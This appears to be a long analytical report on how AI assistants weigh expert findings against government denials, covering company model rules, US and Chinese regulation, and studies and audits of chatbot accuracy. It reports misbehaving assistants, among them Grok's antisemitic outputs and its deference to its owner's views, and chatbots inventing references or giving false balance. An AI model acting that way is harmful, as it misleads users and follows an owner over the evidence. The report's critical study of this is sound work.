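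Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, by a group of climate policy opponents from oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy organisations. The group wanted to recruit and train sympathetic scientists, and it would measure success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. By that measure, it could succeed without winning the argument, as long as the argument continued. Publicity can raise a claim's standing even among specialists. Dunwoody cites a study in which medical papers covered by the New York Times received almost 75 percent more citations than similar papers it ignored.

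An assistant does better to assess each claim in a government's denial than to hide the denial, which users will come across anyway and wonder why the assistant kept quiet. Going claim by claim gives the government credit only for what it can support. But a government could exploit this approach by publishing sixty pages of weak objections, because an assistant that worked through them all would create an impression of serious doubt. The assistant should concentrate on objections that would change the classification if they were correct.

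The more assistants rely on an expert body for the consensus, the more a government or campaign group gains by influencing that body. The change to the CDC's autism page shows the risk, since an assistant that trusts the CDC by name can end up repeating whatever the page now says.

False doubt can also cost lives, as it did when Mbeki's government delayed AIDS treatment. In Gaza, the IPC Famine Review Committee described a recurring cycle in which restrictions on supplies drove up hunger, the IPC raised the alarm, more supplies came in, and the restrictions later returned. If the alarms helped to bring in food, anything that made people ignore them was dangerous. (Israel disputes how much credit the IPC deserves.)

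But false certainty also does harm. COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued that the famine finding obstructed aid and rewarded extremism. They didn't show that it had, but a mistaken finding could result in food going to the wrong place. The danger of delay is a good reason to put the finding in the first sentence, but not to overstate the evidence for it.

### Where each style fails

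Both-sides answers fail worst when anyone can look up the facts. Terzian discusses how the BBC covered the Conservative Party's claim, during Britain's 2019 election, that it was building 40 new hospitals. Public documents contradicted the claim. The BBC's fact-checkers said so on its website, but its main television news reported the claim and the Labour leader's rebuttal without saying which was right. An assistant would make the same mistake if it were asked whether the IPC had lowered its malnutrition threshold for the Gaza report and replied only that Israel says yes and the IPC says no, when the 2021 manual settles the question.

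An assistant that presents both sides can even report a disagreement that doesn't exist. For example, it might read a headline like Halabi's about Israel rejecting the July 2026 report and conclude that the two sides disagree about whether Gaza is in famine now.

An answer that states the consensus can go out of date, as "Yes, there is famine in Gaza" has since August 2025. Answering only "no" would leave out that conditions were still at crisis levels, as AP reported in July 2026.

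They also have trouble where a body has made no classification. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2025) reviewed the work of analysts who put 40 percent of households in North Gaza in Catastrophe, twice the share that the famine threshold for food requires. The Committee declined to classify famine there for lack of data. If an assistant replied only that the IPC had not found famine in North Gaza, the user would probably take this as good news.

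Labels that carry a moral judgment are even harder to handle. If someone asks whether Israel starved Gaza, the Committee's phrase "entirely man-made" doesn't justify a "yes", because the question is also about intent and guilt. The assistant can report what the IPC found about food and access, say that Israel denies a policy of starvation, and leave intent to courts and historians. It should present several views on the part of the question that concerns values.

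Claim-by-claim answers take a long time to read. Israel's report lists nine main errors, and answering each in 40 words would take 360 words. Each answer could also be wrong. If an assistant judged each objection correctly 90 percent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all nine right only 39 percent of the time.

The neat verdicts can also suggest more precision than there is. The "probably" at the start of the specimen answer is the assistant's own judgment, not a calculation. And a user who sees one objection marked "right" and another "wrong" may call it a draw, although the two don't matter equally. Whether the IPC invented its threshold in 2025 bears on Israel's reliability but not on how many children were malnourished, while the missing death survey could decide the whole question.

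Gerken lists similar obstacles for journalists, who often lack the expertise, the space or the reader's attention to explain the evidence. Space is less of a problem for an assistant, because the user can ask for more. The attributed answer is therefore the best starting point for a short question like the one about Gaza City. It gives the finding, the main weakness and the denial in four sentences, and the assistant can go through Israel's objections if the user wants to know whether they are sound.

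### When the denying government is an ally

Boykoff and Boykoff argued that balanced coverage in American newspapers gave their own government room to delay action on climate change. An assistant may likewise be gentler with its home government, or with an ally, than with a government that few of its users support.

One way to check for bias is to change only the country. A tester could place Kelmar, the invented district where aid workers found famine with reasonable evidence in June, first in a country allied with the assistant's home state and then in a rival one, with the same figures and the same denial. If the assistant begins with "Yes, according to the IPC" in one case and "This is disputed" in the other, it is reacting to the country's name. The tester should 
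check verbs the same way, since "Sudan claims" sounds less believable than "Israel says".

Real cases are harder to compare because the same standard can produce different answers. An assistant can reasonably be more confident about the 2024 famine in Zamzam camp than about the one in Gaza City, because surveyors had measured deaths in Zamzam. It can also give more space to Israel's objections than to Sudan's. Both differences are based on evidence, and neither answer should depend on the fact that Israel is an American ally and Sudan isn't.

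An assistant should apply the same standard to the government of the country where it was made. If an American company's assistant reports Sudan's denial as a denial, it should treat the CDC's new page on vaccines and autism the same way, and say that WHO's review of the studies found no link. It also shouldn't be harsher on the US government to prove its independence. If a hostile government published tables as detailed as Israel's, the assistant should read them just as carefully.

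## What do AI companies and governments tell assistants to do?

Several AI companies publish the rules behind their assistants' answers. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the behaviour they train their models towards, and xAI publishes system prompts for its assistant, Grok. The US government also sets conditions for the AI it buys, and China regulates what assistants may tell the public.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

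OpenAI's rules for its models are in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". Its example of a factual question is "Is the Earth flat?" On most moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, OpenAI told them to explain the different views without choosing one.

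This amounts to the consensus position on findings and the both-sides position on values. OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view, though hardly anyone needs guidance on cases as clear as the flat Earth. When a topic has several serious perspectives, the assistant should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. If most people in a country believe their government's denial of a famine, the denial is widely accepted but may have very little evidence behind it. The rule doesn't specify which should count for more.

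OpenAI's example about Tiananmen Square is closer to the disputes over famine. In the answer OpenAI approves of, the assistant describes the 1989 protests and massacre and explains that China censors discussion of them. It doesn't present the Chinese government's version as a second side. OpenAI rejects both a refusal and a description of the square's cultural importance that leaves out the massacre.

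OpenAI also ranks outcomes from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. An assistant can't decide when to hedge from this ranking alone, because the decision depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. If the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points, an assistant that is 73 percent sure there was a famine can expect 0.92 points from a confident "yes" and 0.46 from a hedged one, so it should not hedge. But if a confident wrong answer scores −4, which also fits the ranking, the expected score for a confident "yes" falls to 0.38 and the assistant should hedge.

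OpenAI also asks the assistant to be more cautious when a mistake could do serious harm. It tells the assistant to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, so the assistant would probably say "I think so" rather than "73 percent".

OpenAI lets developers and users override its objectivity rule. In one example, a developer tells the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI counts the one-sided answer as correct. A ministry could presumably build a chatbot to defend its denial of a famine, as long as it followed OpenAI's usage policies, which forbid some kinds of deception.

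OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) includes a commitment never to use system messages in ChatGPT "to intentionally compromise objectivity". The commitment matters because OpenAI's system messages rank above the objectivity rule and so could override it.

In the December 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI promised that adapting ChatGPT to a particular country would not override rules like the one on objectivity, "except as it relates to legal compliance". It also promised to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws. A government that wanted ChatGPT to repeat its denial might therefore have more success passing a law than issuing a public statement.

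OpenAI updated the Spec again in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, someone who asks why the IPC halved its malnutrition threshold for Gaza is relying on a false premise.

### Anthropic's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its assistant, Claude. According to the document, it "directly shapes Claude's behavior" because Anthropic uses it in training.

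Anthropic's constitution for Claude compares Claude's position to that of a judge or civil servant, who has to serve people of all political views. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and keep any opinions on divisive political issues to itself. This reticence mainly applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it, and the constitution rules out "false balance".

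Anthropic's example of clear evidence is the roundness of the Earth, the same easy case the other company uses. The finding on vaccines and autism would also count as clear. The Gaza famine is harder to place because the evidence on deaths is ambiguous, while the evidence that the IPC already had its 15 percent threshold in 2021 is clear. Treating the whole dispute as ambiguous would lead Claude to give a both-sides answer even on the threshold, and treating it all as clear would lead Claude to overstate the evidence for the famine. The constitution leaves this choice to Claude's judgment.

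Anthropic also wants Claude to care about the truth enough to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. This would have helped with the IPCC's mistaken claim about Himalayan glaciers, but it could do harm if a model overestimated its own ability to find mistakes.

### Grok, Gemini and Llama

Fortune (2025) reported that xAI told Grok in a July 2025 system prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". In the same prompt, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" views as long as it could substantiate them. In a version from two months earlier, xAI had warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or the media.

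xAI changed these instructions several times that month. After Grok praised Adolf Hitler and made antisemitic remarks, the company apologised and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" wording, according to The Decoder. On 11 July it told Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media", and on 15 July it went back to an earlier prompt. One person can also change a prompt without permission. In May an xAI employee had added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, and Grok repeated the idea in public.

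The instruction about media bias is partly sensible. Newspapers do have political leanings, and Grok could still report a malnutrition rate because it isn't a "subjective viewpoint". But assistants often learn about IPC findings from news articles, and xAI included no similar warning about governments, which also have interests.

The Decoder reported that the prompt for Grok 4 called for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders" on contentious topics. This would help Grok find Israel's tables as well as the IPC's. The instruction doesn't cover what to do when the parties disagree, and counting the parties could mean counting the same evidence twice.

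Users also noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, although its prompt didn't tell it to. According to an xAI statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own, so it looked for the company's or Musk's. xAI then added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent" analysis. That line is a good reason for Grok to ignore Musk's view of a famine, but not the IPC's, because Grok can't measure malnutrition in children itself.

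Google and Meta have published less on this subject. Under Google's policy guidelines, its Gemini app should avoid medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus. Google comes closer than the other companies to specifying what should settle a dispute, but it doesn't explain who decides what the consensus is now that WHO and the CDC disagree. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said it wanted them to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue. That is a reasonable aim for arguments about abortion, but a model that presented both sides on whether vaccines cause autism would mislead people.

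### Would a bias test punish a correct answer?

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias, and a company may train its models to score well on such a test. If the test counted firm statements of disputed findings as bias, models might learn to avoid making them.

OpenAI described its test in October 2025. It uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, and words the questions on each topic in several ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model then checks the answers for five problems:

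- dismissing the user's view
- echoing and amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the assistant's own
- covering one perspective when several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without good reason

The attributed answer about Gaza City from the previous section should pass this test, because it credits the finding to the IPC and mentions Israel's denial. The bare "yes" could fail for covering only one perspective, but only if the grader considers Israel's denial a legitimate perspective on what happened, which depends on the grader's own view of the evidence. The claim-by-claim answer gives the assistant's own conclusion that famine "probably did occur". A careless grader might mistake this for a political opinion, although it is a judgment about hunger and deaths.

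OpenAI left web search out of the test because, it said, separate systems find and select the sources. A good score therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT chooses well between the IPC's website and a government's.

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy, and the other for an essay in favour of the Republicans'. A model judges whether Claude's two answers show equal effort and quality. It also checks whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether Claude refused either request.

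This works well for policy disputes. But suppose a tester asked for one essay arguing that the MMR vaccine causes autism and another arguing that it doesn't. An honest assistant would have far better evidence for the second essay and would probably add a warning to the first. A grader looking for equal treatment could mark it down for both differences. Anthropic designed the test mainly around American party politics and requests to help one side, so a direct question like "Was there famine in Gaza City?" doesn't fit its format. Still, a model trained to do well on the pairs might wrongly give both sides equal treatment on factual questions too.

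OpenAI also has a broader test of how well its models follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking scored each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and they counted a median of 6 or 7 as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent.

That is a clear improvement, though Guo and Wolfe expected some of it because the Spec had changed since OpenAI trained the older models. The test averages fewer than three prompts per point, so it can't show how well a model handles disputed findings. Guo and Wolfe also say their prompts describe simple, everyday situations.

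A test for disputed findings would need questions where one side is known to have stronger evidence, and it would reward a model for matching its confidence to the evidence. It could also include the Kelmar comparison from the previous section, to check for bias towards an ally.

### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be "truth-seeking", which includes prioritizing historical accuracy and scientific inquiry and admitting uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The models must also be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

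In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put both conditions into their contracts and to collect documents from suppliers, such as usage policies and descriptions of each model. For some purchases, agencies can ask for more, including the results of bias tests. Under the order, a supplier that breaks the conditions and doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model.

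Neither document tells a model to prefer the government's account to an expert body's. Read literally, the truth-seeking condition supports the attributed answer about Gaza, which gives the finding and states that nobody had measured the deaths. The condition would also support telling a federal employee that the CDC's current page on vaccines and autism contradicts the research.

But the agencies that decide whether a model complies belong to the same administration that changed the CDC's page. On the day Trump signed the order, his administration published an AI plan that called for removing references to misinformation and climate change from a federal guide to AI risks. A company that wanted to keep its contracts might soften its model's answers on vaccines or the climate without anyone asking it to.

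Defenders of the order say that a government can choose what it buys, as any customer can, and that taxpayers shouldn't pay for models that distort facts. In early 2024, for example, Google's image generator produced racially diverse Vikings and American founders, and Google admitted the mistake. Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object that the order lets officials use public contracts to influence the output of AI models. They add that the effects could reach ordinary users, because companies may not want to build a separate model for the government.

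Both arguments are reasonable. The published conditions would do little harm if agencies applied them literally, and might even help. The risk comes from vague terms like "ideological dogmas", which officials can interpret as they like.

### China's content rules

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect in August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their services from producing prohibited content, such as material that threatens national security or damages the country's image. They must also take effective measures to make answers more accurate. An early draft required all content to be true and accurate, which no language model can guarantee.

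A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk and explains how companies should check their models. Companies should prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Some of the questions it should answer concern China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

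For services such as medical advice, the standard treats answers that seriously contradict basic science as a risk, so on most medical questions a Chinese assistant can follow the same experts as any other. The conflict comes when an expert finding embarrasses the Chinese government. In January 2023, for example, WHO said that China's official figures understated deaths from its COVID-19 wave. Although the rules don't tell an assistant to choose the official figures over WHO's, a company faces penalties for content that damages the country's image and risks much less by leaving out WHO's criticism.

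Chinese regulators present the rules as a balance between developing AI and keeping it safe, and the limit on refusals protects users from an assistant that won't discuss anything. Critics call the rules censorship because the rules can prevent people from learning that an official account is wrong. Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, warned colleagues about a SARS-like illness, and around the start of 2020 the police reprimanded him for spreading false statements. They withdrew the reprimand in March, after he died of COVID-19. An assistant that deferred to the police in January would have dismissed an early warning of the pandemic.

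### The Gaza finding under each set of rules

On 27 August 2025 every member of the UN Security Council except the US backed a statement supporting the IPC's work on Gaza, so China's official position agreed with the expert body. The US disagreed, and its acting ambassador questioned the credibility of the IPC's report.

| Rules | What they suggest for "Was there famine in Gaza City in August 2025?" | What they leave open |
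|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Lead with the best-supported answer and mention the uncertainty about deaths | Whether wide acceptance of a denial earns it more space |
| Anthropic's constitution | Be plain about the clear parts and balanced about the ambiguous ones | Which parts are ambiguous |
| xAI's prompt for Grok 4 (July 2025) | Look for sources from the IPC, Israel and others | How to weigh them |
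| US procurement rules | Be truthful and admit that the data are incomplete | Whether an American official's doubts make the information "contradictory" |
| China's content rules | State the finding, since China supports it | Whether to report a finding that China disputes |

An assistant could give the attributed answer under any of these rules. Under most of them, it could also defend a both-sides answer by treating the evidence as ambiguous or the information as contradictory.

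The largest gap is in how to identify reliable sources. OpenAI's rule depends on "reliable sources" and the US order on "reliable information", but neither lists the bodies that qualify or explains how to recognise them. Anthropic tells Claude to be sceptical of unreliable websites but leaves Claude to judge which ones are unreliable. OpenAI bars its assistant from following instructions on a web page unless someone with authority allows it, so a ministry shouldn't be able to control the assistant by hiding a command in a press release. But the assistant still has to decide whether to believe the press release.

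AI companies have a good reason not to publish a fixed list of trusted sources. If OpenAI had named the CDC as a reliable source on vaccines in 2024, the rule would have pointed ChatGPT to the wrong page by the end of 2025. Governments could also pressure the company to add their own agencies to the list or remove the IPC. But training still teaches a model to trust some sources more than others, and without a list or any published criteria, users have no way to see or challenge the result.

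Companies could instead publish criteria, such as whether a body shows its data, names its method and answers its critics, along with a few difficult examples. If OpenAI showed which answers it would accept about the August 2025 famine finding or the CDC's page on autism, people would learn much more about its rule than they do from the flat-Earth example.

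## How do assistants weigh sources now, and how accurate are they?

In their published rules, AI companies mostly leave training to determine which sources an assistant trusts. Researchers study the result through experiments and audits. In experiments, they change only the source and see whether the model's answer changes, which is better for finding causes. In audits, they ask finished products questions with known answers and count the mistakes, which is closer to what users see.

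### Government agencies against newspapers and strangers

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, choose between sources that contradict each other. The study used 7,440 pairs of descriptions, based on 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other things. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Because the facts were fictional, the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training.

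The researchers then attached a fictional source to each description. There were four kinds:

- a government agency, such as the civil registry of a made-up town
- a local newspaper
- a private person with an ordinary name
- a social media account with a random username

The model had to pick one of the two details. The researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer, first without sources and then with them. Suppose a model gives one birth date a probability of 52 percent when neither description has a source, and 70 percent when that date comes from a civil registry and the other from a stranger. The effect of the sources is then 18 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because models sometimes favour an option for its position.

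All 13 models gave more weight to a description with a source than to one without. In the combined ranking, government agencies came first and newspapers second, ahead of private people and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 models individually preferred both agencies and newspapers to either of the other two. Models also favoured newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers, but a person's age or gender made little difference.

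This ranking doesn't show whether a model would believe a ministry over the IPC, because none of the four kinds of source was a scientific or international body. The government agencies in the experiment were also ones that would normally hold the record in question. A civil registry records births, so it makes sense to trust it over a stranger about when someone was born. A foreign ministry that rejects a malnutrition rate is just as official, but it hasn't measured any children. A model that has learned to trust any official source would trust both equally.

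In another version of the test, the models could also answer "Can't be answered". That was a sensible choice when neither description had a source, because nothing showed which was correct. Most models rarely chose it. The average probability a model gave it ranged from 0.2 percent for two versions of OLMo-2 to 59 percent for one version of Qwen2.5. Rarely choosing this answer would do harm in a case like the two phone surveys of hunger in Gaza, where nobody knows which was closer to the truth and an assistant should say so.

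### Two copies of the same post

Repetition reversed the models' preferences. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media accounts, the most and least trusted kinds of source, and gave the social media claim extra support in three ways:

| Support for the social media claim | Average change in preference | What the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, from two different accounts | 34 points | The social media claim |
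| Two copies, both from the same account | 30 points | The social media claim |
| One copy, naming two accounts | 6 points | The government agency |

The models responded more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it. Repeating a claim had a large effect, even when the second copy came from the same account and added no evidence, while adding a second account had little effect when the claim appeared only once.

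An assistant that searches the web will often find repeated text, because news outlets reprint each other's stories. A search about Gaza might return ten articles quoting "There is no famine in Gaza", or ten quoting the IPC. The number of copies mostly reflects what editors thought was newsworthy that day. Repetition could therefore help either side, but it favors short, quotable statements over evidence such as a table of arm measurements.

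Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced its effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to respond to a repeated claim as it had originally responded to a single copy, and also gave it an instruction about credibility. When the model compared a government agency's claim with one that had no source, this cut the effect of repetition by 79 percent and kept most of the model's original preference for the agency.

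So companies can reduce the effect of repetition, but this method preserves a model's existing ranking of sources. If a model gives ministries too much weight, the method will make it do so more consistently.

The experiment was also simpler than real use. The models had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and they were older and mostly much smaller than today's leading assistants. A model that can reason might detect that two tables are identical. The competing facts were equally plausible, whereas in a real dispute a model may have already learned facts that make one side less plausible.

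### Famous names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 12 models using the names of real news outlets, research journals and conferences, and online shops. In a typical test, a model was given two news stories with the same meaning, each labelled with a different outlet's name, and had to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. If it kept choosing the same outlet, the name must have made the difference.

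Several models, especially the larger ones, strongly preferred some sources over others, and these models tended to agree with one another. Asking a second assistant is therefore a weaker check than it seems, because both may favor the same source names for the same reasons.

Some of these preferences were sensible. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time when the subject was health, but only 19 percent of the time when it was computer vision. An assistant needs the same kind of judgment to trust the IPC on malnutrition but not on whether a government broke the law. The experiment didn't include governments or classification bodies, so it's unclear whether models have learned this distinction.

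Other preferences depended on how the name was written. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time when given the full name, but only 53 percent when given the organisation's handle on X. If models rely on how a name looks, someone could also make them favour a source by giving it a name that resembles a respected one.

Telling the models to disregard the source mostly didn't work. Asking them which sources they prefer isn't reliable either. Schuster and colleagues found that in 38 of 195 comparisons, models followed the source they rated as less credible in the experiment. A user who asks an assistant whether it trusts the IPC may therefore get an answer that doesn't match how the assistant uses an IPC report.

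### State media in the training text

Models learn which sources to trust partly from text that governments can influence. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom.

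The comparison between countries is only a correlation. People in a country without a free press may write favourably about their government out of fear, or because they like it, and a model would learn from their writing as well as from state media. To test whether state media can make a model more favourable, the researchers gave an open-weight model extra training on material from China's state-coordinated media. Its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference in commercial assistants is due to state media.

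The study measured how favourable the answers were to a government, and a favourable answer can still give the right death rate. But the result suggests that assistants will give an official denial the most weight in a language where the denying government controls most of what people publish. Chinese regulators can influence a Chinese company's assistant directly through their content rules. A government can also have some influence over foreign assistants, without any rule, through the text they are trained on.

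People who read more than one language can check for this by asking the same question in each and comparing the facts in the answers. For example, an assistant might mention in English, but not in Chinese, that WHO criticised China's COVID-19 figures.

### Fifteen false stories

In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how well chatbots handle false stories from governments. They chose 15 stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story they wrote a neutral question ("Did this happen?") and a leading one ("Why did this happen?"). They put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with internet access.

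One story was about a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled in June. Pro-Russian outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots pointed out that the premise was wrong.

NPR scored each answer with three questions:

1. Did it begin with an accurate yes or no, or by challenging the false premise?
2. Did it accurately analyse the premise or the sources at any point?
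3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it met all three conditions. An answer that met none was a complete failure, and one that met only some was "muddled", which NPR also counted as a failure. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

That result is good, but too imprecise to rank the chatbots. If a chatbot gave successful debunks on three-quarters of the 30 questions, its true rate on similar questions could be anywhere from about 60 to 90 percent. The real uncertainty is even larger because the questions came in pairs about the same story.

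NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search results, this time counting as failures only the cases in which nothing challenged the false story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the links below them, although overall they still debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries usually got the answer right, Microsoft Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its score is based on fewer than 15 answers.

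This contrast matters because many people read AI search summaries without choosing to consult an AI. Someone who types a question about famine into a search engine may get a worse answer than someone who asks the same company's chatbot.

### Was the scoring too strict?

Google disagreed with the method. It said many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. DuckDuckGo made a similar complaint.

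Google is right that a muddled answer can still help a careful reader. Half of the questions were worded as if the false story were true, which would make the test harder than everyday use if most people ask more neutrally. The failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary users get false information. But false stories are most dangerous to people who have just heard them, and those people do ask leading questions.

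One of Meta AI's answers shows why NPR didn't give credit for late corrections. The testers asked about a false claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end, after many readers would have stopped.

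The same rule is useful for disputes about expert findings. If an assistant opens with "Israel says there is no famine" and gets to the IPC's evidence five paragraphs later, it has included all the facts, but many users will remember only the denial.

A bigger limitation is that every story in the test was false. A chatbot that rejected anything from Moscow, Beijing or Tehran would have got a perfect score without weighing any evidence. NPR and NewsGuard didn't include true statements by the same governments, or false ones by the US or its allies. The results therefore show that chatbots are fairly good at resisting known propaganda from America's rivals, but not how they would handle a denial like Israel's, which comes from an American ally and is right on some points and wrong on others.

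### Where the wrong answers came from

Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. The sites may have misled it, but this pattern doesn't prove that they did. If little else had been written about a story, Claude would have had few better pages to cite and would also have been more likely to get the story wrong.

A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich supports this second explanation. Wack found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that models may do much better once fact-checks of a claim are in their training data.

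On this evidence, assistants should do fairly well on the Gaza famine finding of August 2025, since both sides have published long arguments and journalists have examined many of them. They are likely to do worse in the first hours after a new IPC report, when a government's short statement is widely reported and few people have read the tables. They may also do worse on places like Um Baru in North Darfur, which far fewer people have written about than Gaza City.

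Citations don't guarantee that an answer is right. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine of the factual claims in Google's AI summaries. If each claim independently had that chance of being unsupported, about half of summaries with six claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated, so they weren't necessarily false. But a user couldn't tell from the links whether an unsupported figure came from the IPC or from COGAT.

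Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, suggests asking the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. He told NPR that the second answer is usually better. The request takes one sentence, but it works only if the assistant can find better sources the second time.

### Half of 250 health answers

In February 2025, researchers led by Nicholas Tiller asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok ten questions in each of five health areas: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They published the results in *BMJ Open*. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes the design.

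Experts judged half of the 250 answers "somewhat" or "highly" problematic, meaning they could lead an ordinary person towards a useless treatment or towards harm. The reviewers also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims. Tiller said the chatbots tended towards it and could give wellness blogs much the same weight as scientific journals.

The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. This fits Wack's explanation, since health agencies and journalists have spent decades correcting false claims about vaccines, while people who sell stem cell treatments and sports supplements write much of the material about them. Grok did worst overall, with 29 problematic answers out of 50, and Gemini did best.

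The errors were harder to notice because the chatbots sounded confident and added few caveats. They refused to answer only two of the 250 questions. When the researchers asked for scientific references, the lists were on average only 40 percent complete, and some references were made up.

The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so half is probably too high for everyday questions. The result is also nearly two years old, and companies have replaced these models several times since, so it would be wrong to say in December 2026 that chatbots get half of health questions wrong. The finding on false balance may still hold, because it depends on how companies train models to handle disagreement as well as on what the models know, but a test of old models can't show whether it does.

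### A chatbot that uses only official sources

The US government launched its own chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. The government promises answers "only from official government sources", so it has already decided which sources the chatbot should trust. Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that the chatbot was developed with help from Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok.

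The chatbot immediately contradicted the president. Trump had said that grocery prices had come "way down" since he took office, but the chatbot cited official price data showing that they hadn't. He had also said that the US was "requiring 72 jabs" for children. The chatbot explained that the federal government only issues guidance on vaccines, and that combination vaccines reduce the number of injections. It also told users that federal assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election.

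So an assistant can rely entirely on a government's sources and still reject what the government says. A president's speech and a statistical agency's price index are both official, but only the index is based on measurements. The chatbot's developers had apparently got it to rely on the index over the speech, which is the right choice regardless of one's opinion of the president.

Not all of these answers lasted. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that on 30 September, when asked the same question about election fraud, the chatbot said it didn't provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". It still contradicted Trump's claims about inflation that day.

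Legum calls this censorship, which may be right, but the evidence is mixed. The chatbot refused the question about grocery prices on the afternoon of its launch but was answering such questions again by the evening. Lotz (2026) found in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some users got answers about the election while others got refusals. Officials may have changed the chatbot's instructions, or a badly adjusted filter may have blocked political questions unpredictably. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site, and users had no way to see what had changed.

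Health questions are a harder test, because official sources now contradict the research on some of them. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder, a doctor and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and found that it got some things right and others wrong.

One would expect a mixed result, because the chatbot's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs as health secretary, including the CDC. On the day of the launch, Kennedy said that AI could give patients "a second opinion" better informed than any doctor's. But on vaccines, America.gov can give only his own department's view. If it accurately repeats the CDC's current page on vaccines and autism, it will misstate the research. WHO's review of the same studies would correct the error, but it isn't a US government source.

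An audit of such a chatbot should therefore score whether an answer matches the official source separately from whether it is true. The official source is accurate on grocery prices but not on autism, so an assistant that does exactly what its developers intended will mislead parents about autism.

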